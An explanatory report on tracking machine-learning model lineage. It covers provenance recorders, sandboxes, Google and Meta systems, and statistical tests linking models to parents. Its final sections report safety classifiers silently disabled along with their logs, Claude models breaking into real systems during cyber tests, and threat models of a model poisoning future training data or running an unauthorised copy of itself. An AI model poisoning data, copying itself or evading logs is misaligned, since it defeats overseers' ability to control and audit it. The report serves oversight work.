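To track data sent between machines, LPM signed every network packet so that the receiving machine could verify its origin, which reduced network throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second. Signing once every ten packets raised it to about 1,600. Training clusters exchange data constantly, and their fastest connections bypass the kernel's normal network code, so a recorder that monitors only that code would miss much of the traffic.

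**From file events to statements about models.** A kernel recorder doesn't capture how a program used its files, so it creates false links of the kind Braun and colleagues described. Bates and colleagues give the example of an image tool that converts two pictures to another format in a single process. The recorder links each new picture to both originals. For job 2, it would likewise record M1, D2, W and T as possible influences on M2.

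LPM lets the image tool report which original each copy came from, but accepts the report only if the tool's program file has an approved hash. A checkpoint library could similarly report that M2 started from M1, but the hash would protect less in a Python job, because the program file is the Python interpreter, which has the same hash whatever script it runs. LPM also checks the program only when it starts, so it can't detect a false report from a program that an attacker takes over later.

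Such recorders had found little use by 2017. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) attributes this to their overhead, the volume of data, and designs tied to obsolete kernels or a single system. Its recorder, CamFlow, used standard kernel facilities to make maintenance easier.

Newer recorders often use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run safely inside the kernel without modifying it. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several approaches and found that only eBPF fully met the study's requirements for efficiency, visibility and safety. An eBPF monitor's robustness and portability depend on which parts of the kernel it uses.

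*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to monitor AI agents, which write and start programs that an application's own log may not cover. In a controlled test, one process passed information to another through a file, and the monitor reconstructed this connection, which was missing from the application's log. The monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. If a coding agent launched a short script that filtered D2 before training, such a monitor could record the script's file accesses even if the agent didn't report them.

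### Running a job with only its declared inputs

With a sandbox, the list of inputs exists before the job starts. For job 2, the researcher would submit a manifest that lists M1, D2 and C as inputs and a location for M2 as the output. The platform would start the job in an environment that contains only those input files, and record everything the job read and wrote.

The sandbox would block `finetune.py` from opening W, and the researcher would have to add W to the manifest or remove it from the script. The same would happen with T. The final manifest would be close to complete, because the job could not have used an artifact that was missing from it. If a dataset was not listed, that would be good evidence that the job did not read it. An ordinary provenance statement does not provide this evidence, even at SLSA level 3. But the manifest would not show what the script did with its inputs,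 or what D2 contained.

A sandbox that enforces a manifest has to distinguish between files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that seccomp, a Linux feature for restricting programs, can block a type of operation but has difficulty telling one file path from another. Linux's security modules can enforce rules for file access, so they would suit this task better.

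Chaudhuri and colleagues considered this method the ideal, but thought fully sandboxing training would be difficult and costly. The same obstacles make the higher SLSA levels hard for models to reach. For example, the manifest would have to change whenever a researcher added data to a running job. A missing entry could also waste expensive computing time if the job didn't need the file until hours after it started. Google was considering whether storage logs could fill in part of the provenance so that training would need less sandboxing.

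The table compares what the company would learn from each method.

| Event | Library logging | Access logs | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 2 reads M1 and D2 | Recorded, with exact versions | Recorded as file paths | Declared beforehand and recorded |
| Job 2 reads W | Missing | Recorded | Blocked until declared |
| Job 2 tests on T | Recorded as test data if the call states the purpose | Recorded, but may look like training data | Blocked until declared |
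| Job 3 starts from B | Recorded if it uses the company's libraries | Recorded if the storage keeps logs | Recorded only if every job must use the sandbox |
| Main cost | Integration with each library | Processing and interpretation | Isolation of training hardware and less freedom for researchers |

### Binary Authorization for Borg

The second-to-last row shows that a sandbox gives good coverage only if the company makes it compulsory. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is a compulsory check in use, although it examines code and configuration rather than model lineage.

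Each job on Borg runs under a service identity, such as a service account. The service's owners write a policy specifying which code may use the identity. According to Google, a new job goes through these steps.

1. An employee or automated service submits the job.
2. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the code and configuration meet the policy for that identity.
3. If they do, the controller gives the job a certificate and starts it. Otherwise it refuses the job, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy.
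4. The job uses the certificate to prove its identity when it requests data from other services.

The default policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, and that the code and configuration are in the company's repository, which normally means a second engineer has reviewed them. Google keeps the source for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the repository.

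BAB can also report a job without stopping it. At least once a day, it checks running jobs against the current policies and notifies the owners of any that don't comply. A service can opt out of blocking if its owners give an adequate reason. In an emergency, a developer can override the check but has to write a justification. BAB then logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of its code, and alerts the central security team.

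**Which jobs the rule covers.** Every service on Borg must have a policy, but the policy may require only traceable code, or turn BAB off entirely, if the service has no access to sensitive data or has an approved exception. Google requires protection for identities that can access user data or other sensitive information, but allows testing and development jobs without such access to run under fewer controls.

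Research on models falls partly outside the standard rule. As of May 2024, Google listed "iterative development of machine learning code" among cases poorly suited to human review before deployment. It uses "alternative controls" for these cases but does not describe them. In the running example, the default policy would treat a learning rate supplied on the command line as configuration, so a researcher who wanted to try 30 values would need a review of each change.

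Google's description therefore does not establish whether its training jobs must have a lineage record. A job that reads customers' invoices would probably face stricter controls than one that uses public text. The document defines user data to include proprietary business data, which might cover weights, but the definition does not mention weights. Even under the default policy, BAB would identify the code and settings of job 2 but would identify M1 and D2 only if they appeared in the configuration.

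Google Cloud offers a commercial version of the check, called Binary Authorization, for software that its customers deploy. It can require provenance from Google's Cloud Build system before it allows a deployment.

### Registration as a condition of running or loading

A developer could apply the same mechanism to lineage by requiring a registered entry at certain points. Whether the rule affects job 3 depends on which points the developer chooses.

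| Point of the check | Effect on job 3 | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a job | The job cannot start until it has an entry | Whether the entry is accurate and complete |
| Reading a dataset or checkpoint | The job cannot load B without an entry | Use of copies outside the controlled storage |
| Use of a model as a parent | None at first, but no later job can start from M3 | How many unregistered models exist |
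| Deployment | None unless the company tries to deploy M3 | Everything that never reaches deployment |

A check at the start has the widest coverage, but a single entry may describe very little. If a researcher reserves an interactive machine for a week, the company may have one record for dozens of training processes. A condition on reading data is more specific because it applies whenever a process requests a particular artifact. BAB already lets owners of a service restrict its data to jobs that meet chosen BAB requirements. Restricting B this way would tie the record to the checkpoint M3 descends from.

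Checks on parent models and deployments are easier to introduce because they don't affect exploratory work until somebody wants to build on it. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend using automatic policies to determine whether a model is acceptable for production or for training another model. A team then learns that a parent is unsuitable before spending money on further training, rather than at final approval.

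The company also has to decide what happens when the checking system fails. LPM stops the operation, whereas BAB allows an emergency override and records it. BAB's approach is more practical for a training cluster, as long as somebody reviews the overrides.

Introducing a compulsory rule also takes organisational work. Google recruited volunteers in each product group before making BAB mandatory. It found BAB easier to adopt because most of its teams already shared one code repository, review process, build system and deployment system. Researchers who train models with many different tools share less infrastructure.

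### Company-wide capture since 2024

Much of the work published since Google's paper comes from Meta, which built its lineage system to enforce privacy rules. Meta (2024) found that checks at individual points were hard to maintain, because when a job reads a protected table and writes its results elsewhere, somebody has to extend the protection to the new location and to anything derived from it. With a lineage graph, Meta can apply permissions to data according to its source.

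Meta previously relied on code inspection and hand-made diagrams and spreadsheets, which could not keep pace with billions of lines of changing code (Meta, 2025). Its newer system combines static analysis, which examines code without executing it, with signals from running systems. Static analysis would find the path `/data/d1.csv` if it were written in the script for job 1, but if the researcher supplied the path at launch, only a signal from the running job would reveal it.

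Meta also uses library logging. Its PrivacyLib records reads and writes from inside shared infrastructure, so teams don't have to write their own tracking code (InfoQ, 2026). Other controls check data flows as they happen and can log a violation, block the flow or redirect the data.

One of these controls, Policy Zones, carries privacy labels from one dataset to the next across millions of data flows a day, according to Meta (2025). In Meta's data warehouse, it does this partly by analysing SQL, the standard language for database queries. An SQL query specifies which tables and columns it reads and where the results go. A training script is ordinary code and need not specify them, so the technique would be harder to apply to job 2.

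Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company uses this lineage system for generative AI products. In *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, Jha and Aydin (2026) report that the graph has billions of connections across Meta's web, data-warehouse and AI systems. Automatic capture can therefore operate across a very large company, but the number of connections doesn't measure coverage, and neither do the records of Google's production pipelines.

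*CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) observes that industrial systems accept incomplete lineage in exchange for scale. Meta's system records that a process produced an artifact, but it does not verify that the process worked correctly, and it is not designed to be complete below the level of whole datasets.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds a similar gap in research systems. Some keep detailed provenance that nobody can verify, and others keep unalterable logs that omit the history of individual training examples. If a customer asked the company to remove one invoice, a dataset-level record could not show whether the script had filtered that invoice out of D2 before training M2.

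## Checking a stated parent against the weights

Most models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, and nobody verifies the parents that are listed. Anyone with access to both a model and its claimed parent can test the claim without trusting the record. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the child's weights and outputs stay closer to the parent's than to those of an unrelated model.

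### Rebuilding a family tree from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* presents a method that arranges a collection of models into family trees using only their weights. It starts by measuring the distance between every two models, u and v:

```
distance(u, v) = (1/L) × ( ‖u1 − v1‖ + ‖u2 − v2‖ + ... + ‖uL − vL‖ )
```

Here u1 is the weight matrix of the first layer of u, L is the number of layers, and the bars denote Euclidean distance. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. In the running example, M1 should be close to both B and M2, while B and M2 should be further apart. The method would then link B to M1 and M1 to M2, contradicting a model card that named B as the direct parent of M2.

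The distance between two models doesn't show which came first. The method infers the direction from kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. In the experiments, the kurtosis of the weights fell during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have a lower value than its parent. It rose during general pre-training, which reverses the rule, so users need to know which kind of training each model went through. An algorithm then picks the tree with the smallest total distance, after adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis.

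Most of the tests used image-recognition models. Some had been fully fine-tuned, which can change every weight. Others had been fine-tuned with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some layers. The rank of a correction measures its complexity.

| Collection | Links with the right parent and direction |
|---|---|
| 105 models, LoRA with varying ranks | 100% |
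| 105 models, LoRA with one fixed rank | 96% |
| 105 models, full fine-tuning | 94% |
| 105 models, a mixture of both | 83% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| 121 models in one tree of five generations | 79% |
| Five public versions of Stable Diffusion | 3 of 4 links |

The method assigns a parent to every model except the root of a tree, so each wrong parent is both a false match and a missed one. It has no null hypothesis, the default assumption that a statistical test can reject, so it gives no measure of confidence in an individual link. It separated the unrelated families perfectly, but the researchers had supplied the number of families, which people investigating a real dispute would not know.

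The method still worked after changes that would prevent a hash match. Storing half the models at lower precision reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and setting 90% of the weights to zero reduced it from 89% to 85%. The distance between M1 and a quantised copy of M2 would therefore probably still show that the two are related.

### A test with a null hypothesis

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) also compare weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, but their test gives a p-value, the probability that two models would match at least this closely if they had started from independent random weights.

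The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of components within a layer. The order doesn't affect the output, and when two models start from separate random weights, unit 5 in one has no special connection to unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning normally keeps the units in the same order. An investigator would take these steps to test whether M2 descends from B.

1. In one layer, compare the weights of every unit in B with those of every unit in M2.
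2. Find the one-to-one matching that pairs the most similar units.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between this matching and the original order. It is close to 1 if most units match their own counterparts, and close to 0 if the matching is random.
4. Convert the correlation to a p-value and combine the p-values from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. They identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. An investigator who sets the p-value threshold at 0.01 should expect to wrongly link about 1% of unrelated pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company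 Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

The p-values are exact only if nobody reordered the units after training. A second version of the test drops this assumption by checking whether two sets of weights in the same layer give the same matching of units between the models. Its results aren't exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and stayed near zero for related ones, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which Llama 3.1-8B layers Meta probably kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

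Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. M2 and M3 would both test as related to B and to each other, because all three come from the same starting weights.

### Testing through outputs alone

Many companies let customers query a model but keep its weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same short, unfinished sentences to the suspected parent f and the model g, and calculates how often both choose the same next token:

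```
μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same next token) / (number of prompts)
```

A high value of μ doesn't prove descent, because unrelated models often agree. Pairs of base models in the study agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but the medium and large versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures the agreement between g and a set of control models that are not its ancestors. For each control i, the null hypothesis is that g agrees with f no more often than with that control:

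```
null hypothesis:  μ ≤ μ_i        alternative:  μ > μ_i
```

The tester concludes that f is the parent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control. Each comparison adds a chance of a false match, so a standard correction tightens the thresholds. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Suppose M2 agrees with B on 48% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 3,000 prompts, the p-value for that control is about 0.01, and the test succeeds if the other controls are well behind. With 500 prompts, the p-value is about 0.17, so the tester could not confirm B as the parent.

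Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One contained 100 fine-tuned versions of ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other contained 531 smaller models, of which 383 had a known parent. The test had to pick the parent from all the base models in the collection.

| Prompts | Larger models: wrong parents among those named | Larger models: true parents missed | Smaller models: wrong parents among those named | Smaller models: true parents missed |
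|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 19% | 5% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 14% | 6% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 11% | 8% | 23% |

Using more prompts reduced missed matches but increased false ones, because the test began to detect small similarities between models that were not parent and child. False matches almost disappeared when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as someone checking a model card that already names B would do.

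The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four random controls, only 55% of the parents named for the larger models were correct, and fewer than 10% of those named for the smaller ones. If M2 reads invoices, the controls should include other models that read invoices, or a shared task may look like descent.

The error rates also depend on how the researchers established the true parents. For the larger models, they relied on the uploaders' statements, so a false statement would be treated as the correct answer. For some of the smaller ones, they inferred parents from names, descriptions and similar weights. The candidates were base models, so the results don't show whether the test could tell if M2's direct parent was M1 or B.

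Comparing outputs without controls is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between several models' output probabilities and found that CodeLlama was further from Llama 2, its actual parent, than two unrelated models were.

### Proof of training data

The tests above check only ancestry. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check a developer's account of the training data as well. It built on "proof of learning", a 2021 scheme for proving ownership of a model. Other researchers had by then found weaknesses in that scheme.

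The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would take too much compute, so the verifier combines checks that need less.

The developer must derive the random starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example afterwards would change the order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints. The rule is meant to stop a developer from choosing convenient starting weights or constructing examples that steer the model towards a chosen result.

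**Memorisation.** A model performs unusually well on examples it has just seen. The verifier measures this with the loss, which is larger the worse the model does on an example:

```
memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out examples − loss on that example
```

If a training transcript is honest, average memorisation of each data segment peaks at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on that segment. The verifier can see this pattern by testing only 1% of the data.

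The verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, repeats the training between those checkpoints, and checks whether the result is close to the next reported one.

Choi and colleagues simulated false transcripts for a small version of GPT-2.

| What is false in the transcript | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| It joins checkpoints from two separate jobs | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
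| It fills such a jump with averages of two checkpoints | The averaged checkpoints had not memorised the data listed for them |
| It omits data that the developer used | A larger change in the weights, and a different result on retraining |
| It lists data that the developer did not use | Too many listed examples with low memorisation |

The memorisation test couldn't detect data omitted from the transcript, because the verifier had no omitted examples to test. Retraining did detect the omission when the developer had added 5% computer code to one segment of web text. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a modest addition in a few segments could escape notice. An accepted transcript is therefore reasonable evidence about most of the training data, but not evidence that the model never saw a particular copyrighted work or a few poisoned examples.

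The memorisation and ordering checks would take about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training, but retraining adds to this, and the verifier needs suitable hardware. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and weights. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so the training data doesn't exist in advance.

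For job 2, a verifier could start from M1, retrain on the listed part of D2 and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A transcript that falsely began with B would fail this check. AFTUNE later made a similar check possible without giving the verifier the weights.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Upstage, a South Korean AI company, presented Solar Open 100B as its own model. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, published an analysis on social media suggesting that Upstage might have made it by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the values passing through each layer. The accusation drew attention because South Korea was promoting domestically developed AI. Upstage held an on-site verification meeting in Seoul.

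A similarity of 96.8% is not conclusive, because LayerNorm parameters tend to cluster around a common positive value. Two independent lists of numbers, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 because the shared average dominates the calculation. The technical comparison *solar vs glm* removed this effect by subtracting each list's average before calculating the correlation.

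| Pair | Correlation after subtracting the averages |
|---|---|
| GLM and Solar | About 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM | About 1.0 |
| Comparison with Phi, an independent model | About 0.02 |

These figures greatly weaken the accusation, since Solar looks like the independent model rather than the derived one, but they do not prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch. According to the comparison, LayerNorm parameters alone cannot decide the question, and it would be better to use methods that examine more of the model. Upstage's early checkpoints, with records of when it made them, would be useful evidence that a comparison of finished weights cannot provide.

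A dispute over a Huawei model in July 2025 raised the same problem. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that an entity called HonestAGI claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei replied that it had not built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model. Some commentators objected that the statistic behind the claim, the standard deviation of the parameters, was not enough to establish similarity (zhangxinyue, 2025). Both accusations would have been easier to assess if the accusers had first reported how often their statistic linked models known to be unrelated.

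### Limits of testing a finished model

Heavy further training can hide a parent. Nikolić and colleagues found that the true parent was the closest candidate for 93% of the larger models and 89% of the smaller ones, so more prompts would not have helped identify the parents of the rest. Tests on weights may still work after more training, as the result for Llemma suggests. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the person who customised the model was not trying to defeat the test.

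Distillation may leave no trace in the weights, because the small model can start from random values. Zhu and colleagues count a model that starts this way as independent. They treat DistilGPT2 as a relative of GPT-2, however, and their test confirmed the link, presumably because DistilGPT2's training began with some of GPT-2's weights. Nikolić and colleagues instead list DistilGPT2 as a base model.

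Merging weakens the signal from each parent. In a small experiment for *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, researchers averaged pairs of image models in equal parts and fine-tuned the results. They could identify both parents every time, though one merged group had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and only 0.19 to the other, compared with about zero for an unrelated model. The paper's main method allows each model only one parent, so it would miss one of the two.

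An investigator also needs the right models to compare. If M2's record wrongly named B as its direct parent, the investigator could use the distances to correct it as long as the company still had M1. If the company had deleted M1, the investigator could confirm that M2 descends from B but could not identify the checkpoint in between.

If someone found M3 on an old disk, the same tests could link it to B even though job 3 has no run. But the tests need M3's weights or a way to query it, so they cannot reveal that M3 exists.

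## When insiders choose what to register

The tests on weights can link M3 to B, but somebody first has to find M3. If the company suspects that its tracker is missing jobs, it can estimate how many and then look for them in records that researchers don't write. Both tasks are harder when people left jobs out on purpose than when they forgot to record them.

### Why 98% coverage can mislead

Suppose a company executes 10,000 jobs in a year and its tracker has runs for 9,800 of them, so coverage is 98%. (The counts of jobs, models and computing time in this example and those below are invented.) If the other 200 have no run because somebody forgot a line of code or a job crashed at startup, they will resemble the rest, and the company can scale up from the registered jobs. If 49 registered jobs used the dataset D1, it can expect about one more among the unregistered ones.

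Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 jobs trained on customer records without the approval that company rules require. If the people who ran those jobs registered them as often as everyone else, the tracker would contain about 39 of them. But they have a reason not to register them. If they registered only four, the tracker would still contain 98% of all jobs but only 10% of the jobs an investigator wants to find. Statisticians call the absent records "missing not at random."

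An investigator who finds four such jobs and makes no assumption about the missing 200 can conclude only that the true number lies between 4 and 204. Raising coverage to 99.5% would leave 50 jobs missing and narrow the range to between 4 and 54. Higher coverage helps even when the omissions are deliberate, because it limits how many jobs insiders can hide.

Omissions can be selective without any misconduct. A researcher who tries 30 settings and registers only the best result makes the method look more reliable in the tracker than it is. What people register can also change with the tracker's purpose. People who use it only to compare their own experiments lose nothing by registering a job. If the company later uses the same tracker to enforce data approvals, some of them will have a reason to leave jobs out, and a coverage figure from before the change may no longer hold.

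### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. A company could estimate its number of models in the same way, with the registry as the first catch and a scan of its storage for weight files as the second. Suppose the registry lists 900 models, the scan finds 500, and 450 are on both lists. The registry then includes 90% of the models the scan found, so the method would estimate 1,000 models in total.

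```
share of scanned models that are registered:   450 / 500 = 0.9
estimated total:                               900 / 0.9 = 1,000
```

| | Found by the scan | Not found by the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 450 | 450 |
| Not registered | 50 | Unknown; the estimate gives 50 |

The company has seen 950 different models, and the estimate adds 50 that are on neither list. The estimate assumes the scan finds unregistered models as easily as registered ones. The scan found half of the registered models, so the 50 unregistered models it found should be half of all unregistered models.

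The assumption fails if the same choice affects both lists. Someone who wants to hide a model from colleagues may leave it out of the registry and also delete the weights after using them. Suppose the company has 500 unregistered models and the scan finds only 50 of them. The total is then 1,400, but the three counts are still 900, 500 and 450, so the estimate is still 1,000. If those 50 are only 5% of the unregistered models, the total is 1,900, and the counts and the estimate do not change.

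The estimate will instead be too high if the company archives registered models on disks that the scan skips, because the overlap will then be too small. A third list would help analysts measure how much two of the lists depend on each other, but they would still have to make an assumption about models missing from all three. The only firm result is the minimum of 950.

A single setting can also turn off both a safeguard and its log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the AI company's latest account of the risks from its models, describes a case that Anthropic found in its traffic from data vendors. These are outside firms whose workers rate and correct a model's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, their traffic ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned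 off the log of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months nobody could tell from that log that the classifiers were off. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models during that time.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept transcripts, which did not depend on that setting. It had another model search them and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The mistake still affected what the company told the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the August report had to correct the previous report's risk rating.

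In another case, Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and reported three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. Comparing the two collections corrected the count, but could not establish whether both had missed other transcripts.

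### Reconciling the tracker with the cluster's accounts

A better second list is one that the person running a job doesn't write, such as the records of the cluster's scheduler. The scheduler has to track which machines each job occupies, and its records typically list every job's identifier, user account, start and end times, and number of GPUs.

The simplest comparison is between the total GPU-hours available and the total used by registered jobs. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 720-hour month. If registered jobs account for 7.05 million, the remaining 150,000 are only about 2% of the total, but they are enough for seven jobs of 20,000 GPU-hours each. Each of those jobs would occupy 100 GPUs for more than eight days.

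The remainder also contains ordinary waste, so the company has to break it down:

| Invented account for one month | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 GPUs for 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Registered jobs | 7,050,000 |
| Unexplained at first | 150,000 |
| – Machines under repair | 60,000 |
| – Idle machines | 45,000 |
| – Jobs in the scheduler's accounts with no run | 45,000 |

The last row could contain two large training jobs or hundreds of small ones. The result also depends on the accuracy of the other rows. An error of one percentage point in the estimate of idle time would be 72,000 GPU-hours, more than three of the large jobs would use.

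Small jobs barely change the totals. Fine-tuning a model on eight GPUs for ten hours takes 80 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of one percent of the month's capacity. To find something like job 3, the company has to match individual jobs.

### Matching job by job

1. The company exports the scheduler's list of jobs for the month and the tracker's list of runs.
2. It matches them by job identifier. This works only if each run contains the identifier, so the software that launches jobs should add it automatically. MLflow's standard tags have no field for it.
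3. It compares the times and GPU counts of each matched pair.
4. It asks the owners about jobs that have no run, and about runs that match no job.

Here is what the company in the running example might find, with a fourth job added:

| Job in the scheduler's accounts | GPU-hours | Run in the tracker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 16,000 | `train-M1`, same hours | Match |
| Job 2 | 6,400 | `train-M2`, same hours | Match |
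| Job 3 | 20,000 | None | Nobody registered it |
| Job 4 | 12,000 | `evaluate-M2`, 300 hours | Times do not agree |

The company now knows that job 3 ran, when it started, and which account launched it. It can search the storage logs for that period, find M3's weights if they still exist, and compare them with B.

Some jobs without a registered run will have innocent explanations, since clusters are also used to prepare data and test software. But somebody has to decide which jobs didn't train a model, and if the jobs' owners decide, the company is again relying on declarations.

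A record can match the scheduler's accounts and still misdescribe the job, because the accounts contain the machines and times but not what the program computed. An evaluation rarely takes 12,000 GPU-hours, so job 4 stands out, but if its run record had listed all 12,000, the two records would agree even if the job had trained a model. The accounts also don't show whether job 2 started from M1 or B. Matching improves coverage and makes some false entries easier to notice, but the company still needs access logs, a sandbox or the weights to check a parent or a dataset.

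Auditors can examine a random sample of matched jobs more closely. If they draw the sample from the scheduler's accounts, the people who wrote the jobs can't influence which ones are picked. Suppose 200 of 10,000 jobs have false or missing descriptions and the auditors examine 300. If they recognise every such job they see, they have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. With only seven such jobs, the chance falls to about 19%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a widespread habit than one person's rare exception.

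The scheduler's accounts also omit workstations, cloud machines that a team rents separately, and any cluster with its own scheduler. To find those machines, the company has to compare the accounts with its hardware inventory and bills. An administrator may be able to change the accounts too, so ideally a different team should keep a copy.

### What happened when medical journals required registration

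Medical researchers faced a similar problem, because a sponsor could publish the trials that favoured its drug and leave the rest unpublished. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry. If a trial began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register it before the first patient joined. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

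Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 trials in the main US registry on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%. Part of the increase probably came from a backlog, since the deadline applied to trials that had started earlier.

Large gaps remained three years later. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 reports of cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in 2008 in leading journals, where compliance was probably better than average.

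| Registration of the trial | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 27.6% |
| Only after the trial had ended | 45 | 13.9% |
| In time, but with the main outcome missing or unclear | 39 | 12.1% |
| Late, and with an unclear main outcome | 3 | 0.9% |
| In time, with a clear main outcome | 147 | 45.5% |

Even among the 147 well-registered trials, 46 had a different main outcome in the article than in the registry. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result, so the discrepancies were not random errors.

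Late registration has a close equivalent in machine learning. If a researcher can create a run's entry after seeing how the model turned out, the registry will contain the results somebody wanted to keep. Requiring the entry before the job starts prevents this only if the platform refuses to start the job without it. The journal editors could not stop a trial from starting. They controlled publication, much as a deployment check controls release, so a sponsor that never meant to publish could ignore them.

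Medicine also has the advantage of a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, whereas an AI company's tracker is internal. Mathieu and colleagues could therefore compare the registry's entries with the articles without asking the sponsors.

### What developers disclose about their internal records

Google's 2024 white paper does not give the share of training jobs whose lineage its internal catalogue can reconstruct. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise organisations to work towards answering a list of questions about each model in production, such as who created it, which system trained it and how the data was cleaned. This advice would cover M2 once the company deployed it, but not M3.

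In October 2024, Anthropic's published, non-binding security plans included provenance metadata for software packages and a central store for security logs, according to the company's archive of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The plans did not mention records of a model's parent or training data.

By July 2026 the plans covered model development itself. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic will collect and centralise logs of all critical AI development activities. It will use AI to search them for security threats, concerning behaviour by insiders (both people and AI systems), and training data or processes that conflict with the published principles for its models.

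Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls this goal an "eyes on everything" state and gives a target date of 1 January 2027. The 19 October 2026 version still lists it as a goal. The roadmap's goals are public targets, not firm commitments, and Anthropic has moved other dates when its priorities changed.

The public text leaves several questions open:

- which activities count as critical, and who decides
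- whether a job can start without a record
- whether the records include parent checkpoints and dataset versions
- what share of jobs they cover today
- who can change or delete them

The first question matters most for coverage. If researchers decide whether their own fine-tuning job is critical, they are again choosing what to register.

Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The redactions therefore hide details from outsiders, including researchers, but not from most of the people whose work the records will cover.

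Anthropic has also directly checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, which are the examples and scores it uses to shape a model's behaviour after the initial training, for conflicts with its published principles. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. This is mildly reassuring about the data it sampled from, but it is no evidence about data that nobody had recorded.

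### AI agents with staff permissions

AI agents now launch jobs, edit training code and prepare data with employees' permissions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ways a model could cause serious harm from inside the company, including poisoning the training data of future models and running a persistent unauthorised copy of itself. Lineage records would be relevant to both, because a complete history of a dataset would help investigators find the job that introduced the poisoned examples, and an unauthorised copy would be a model in use without a registered deployment.

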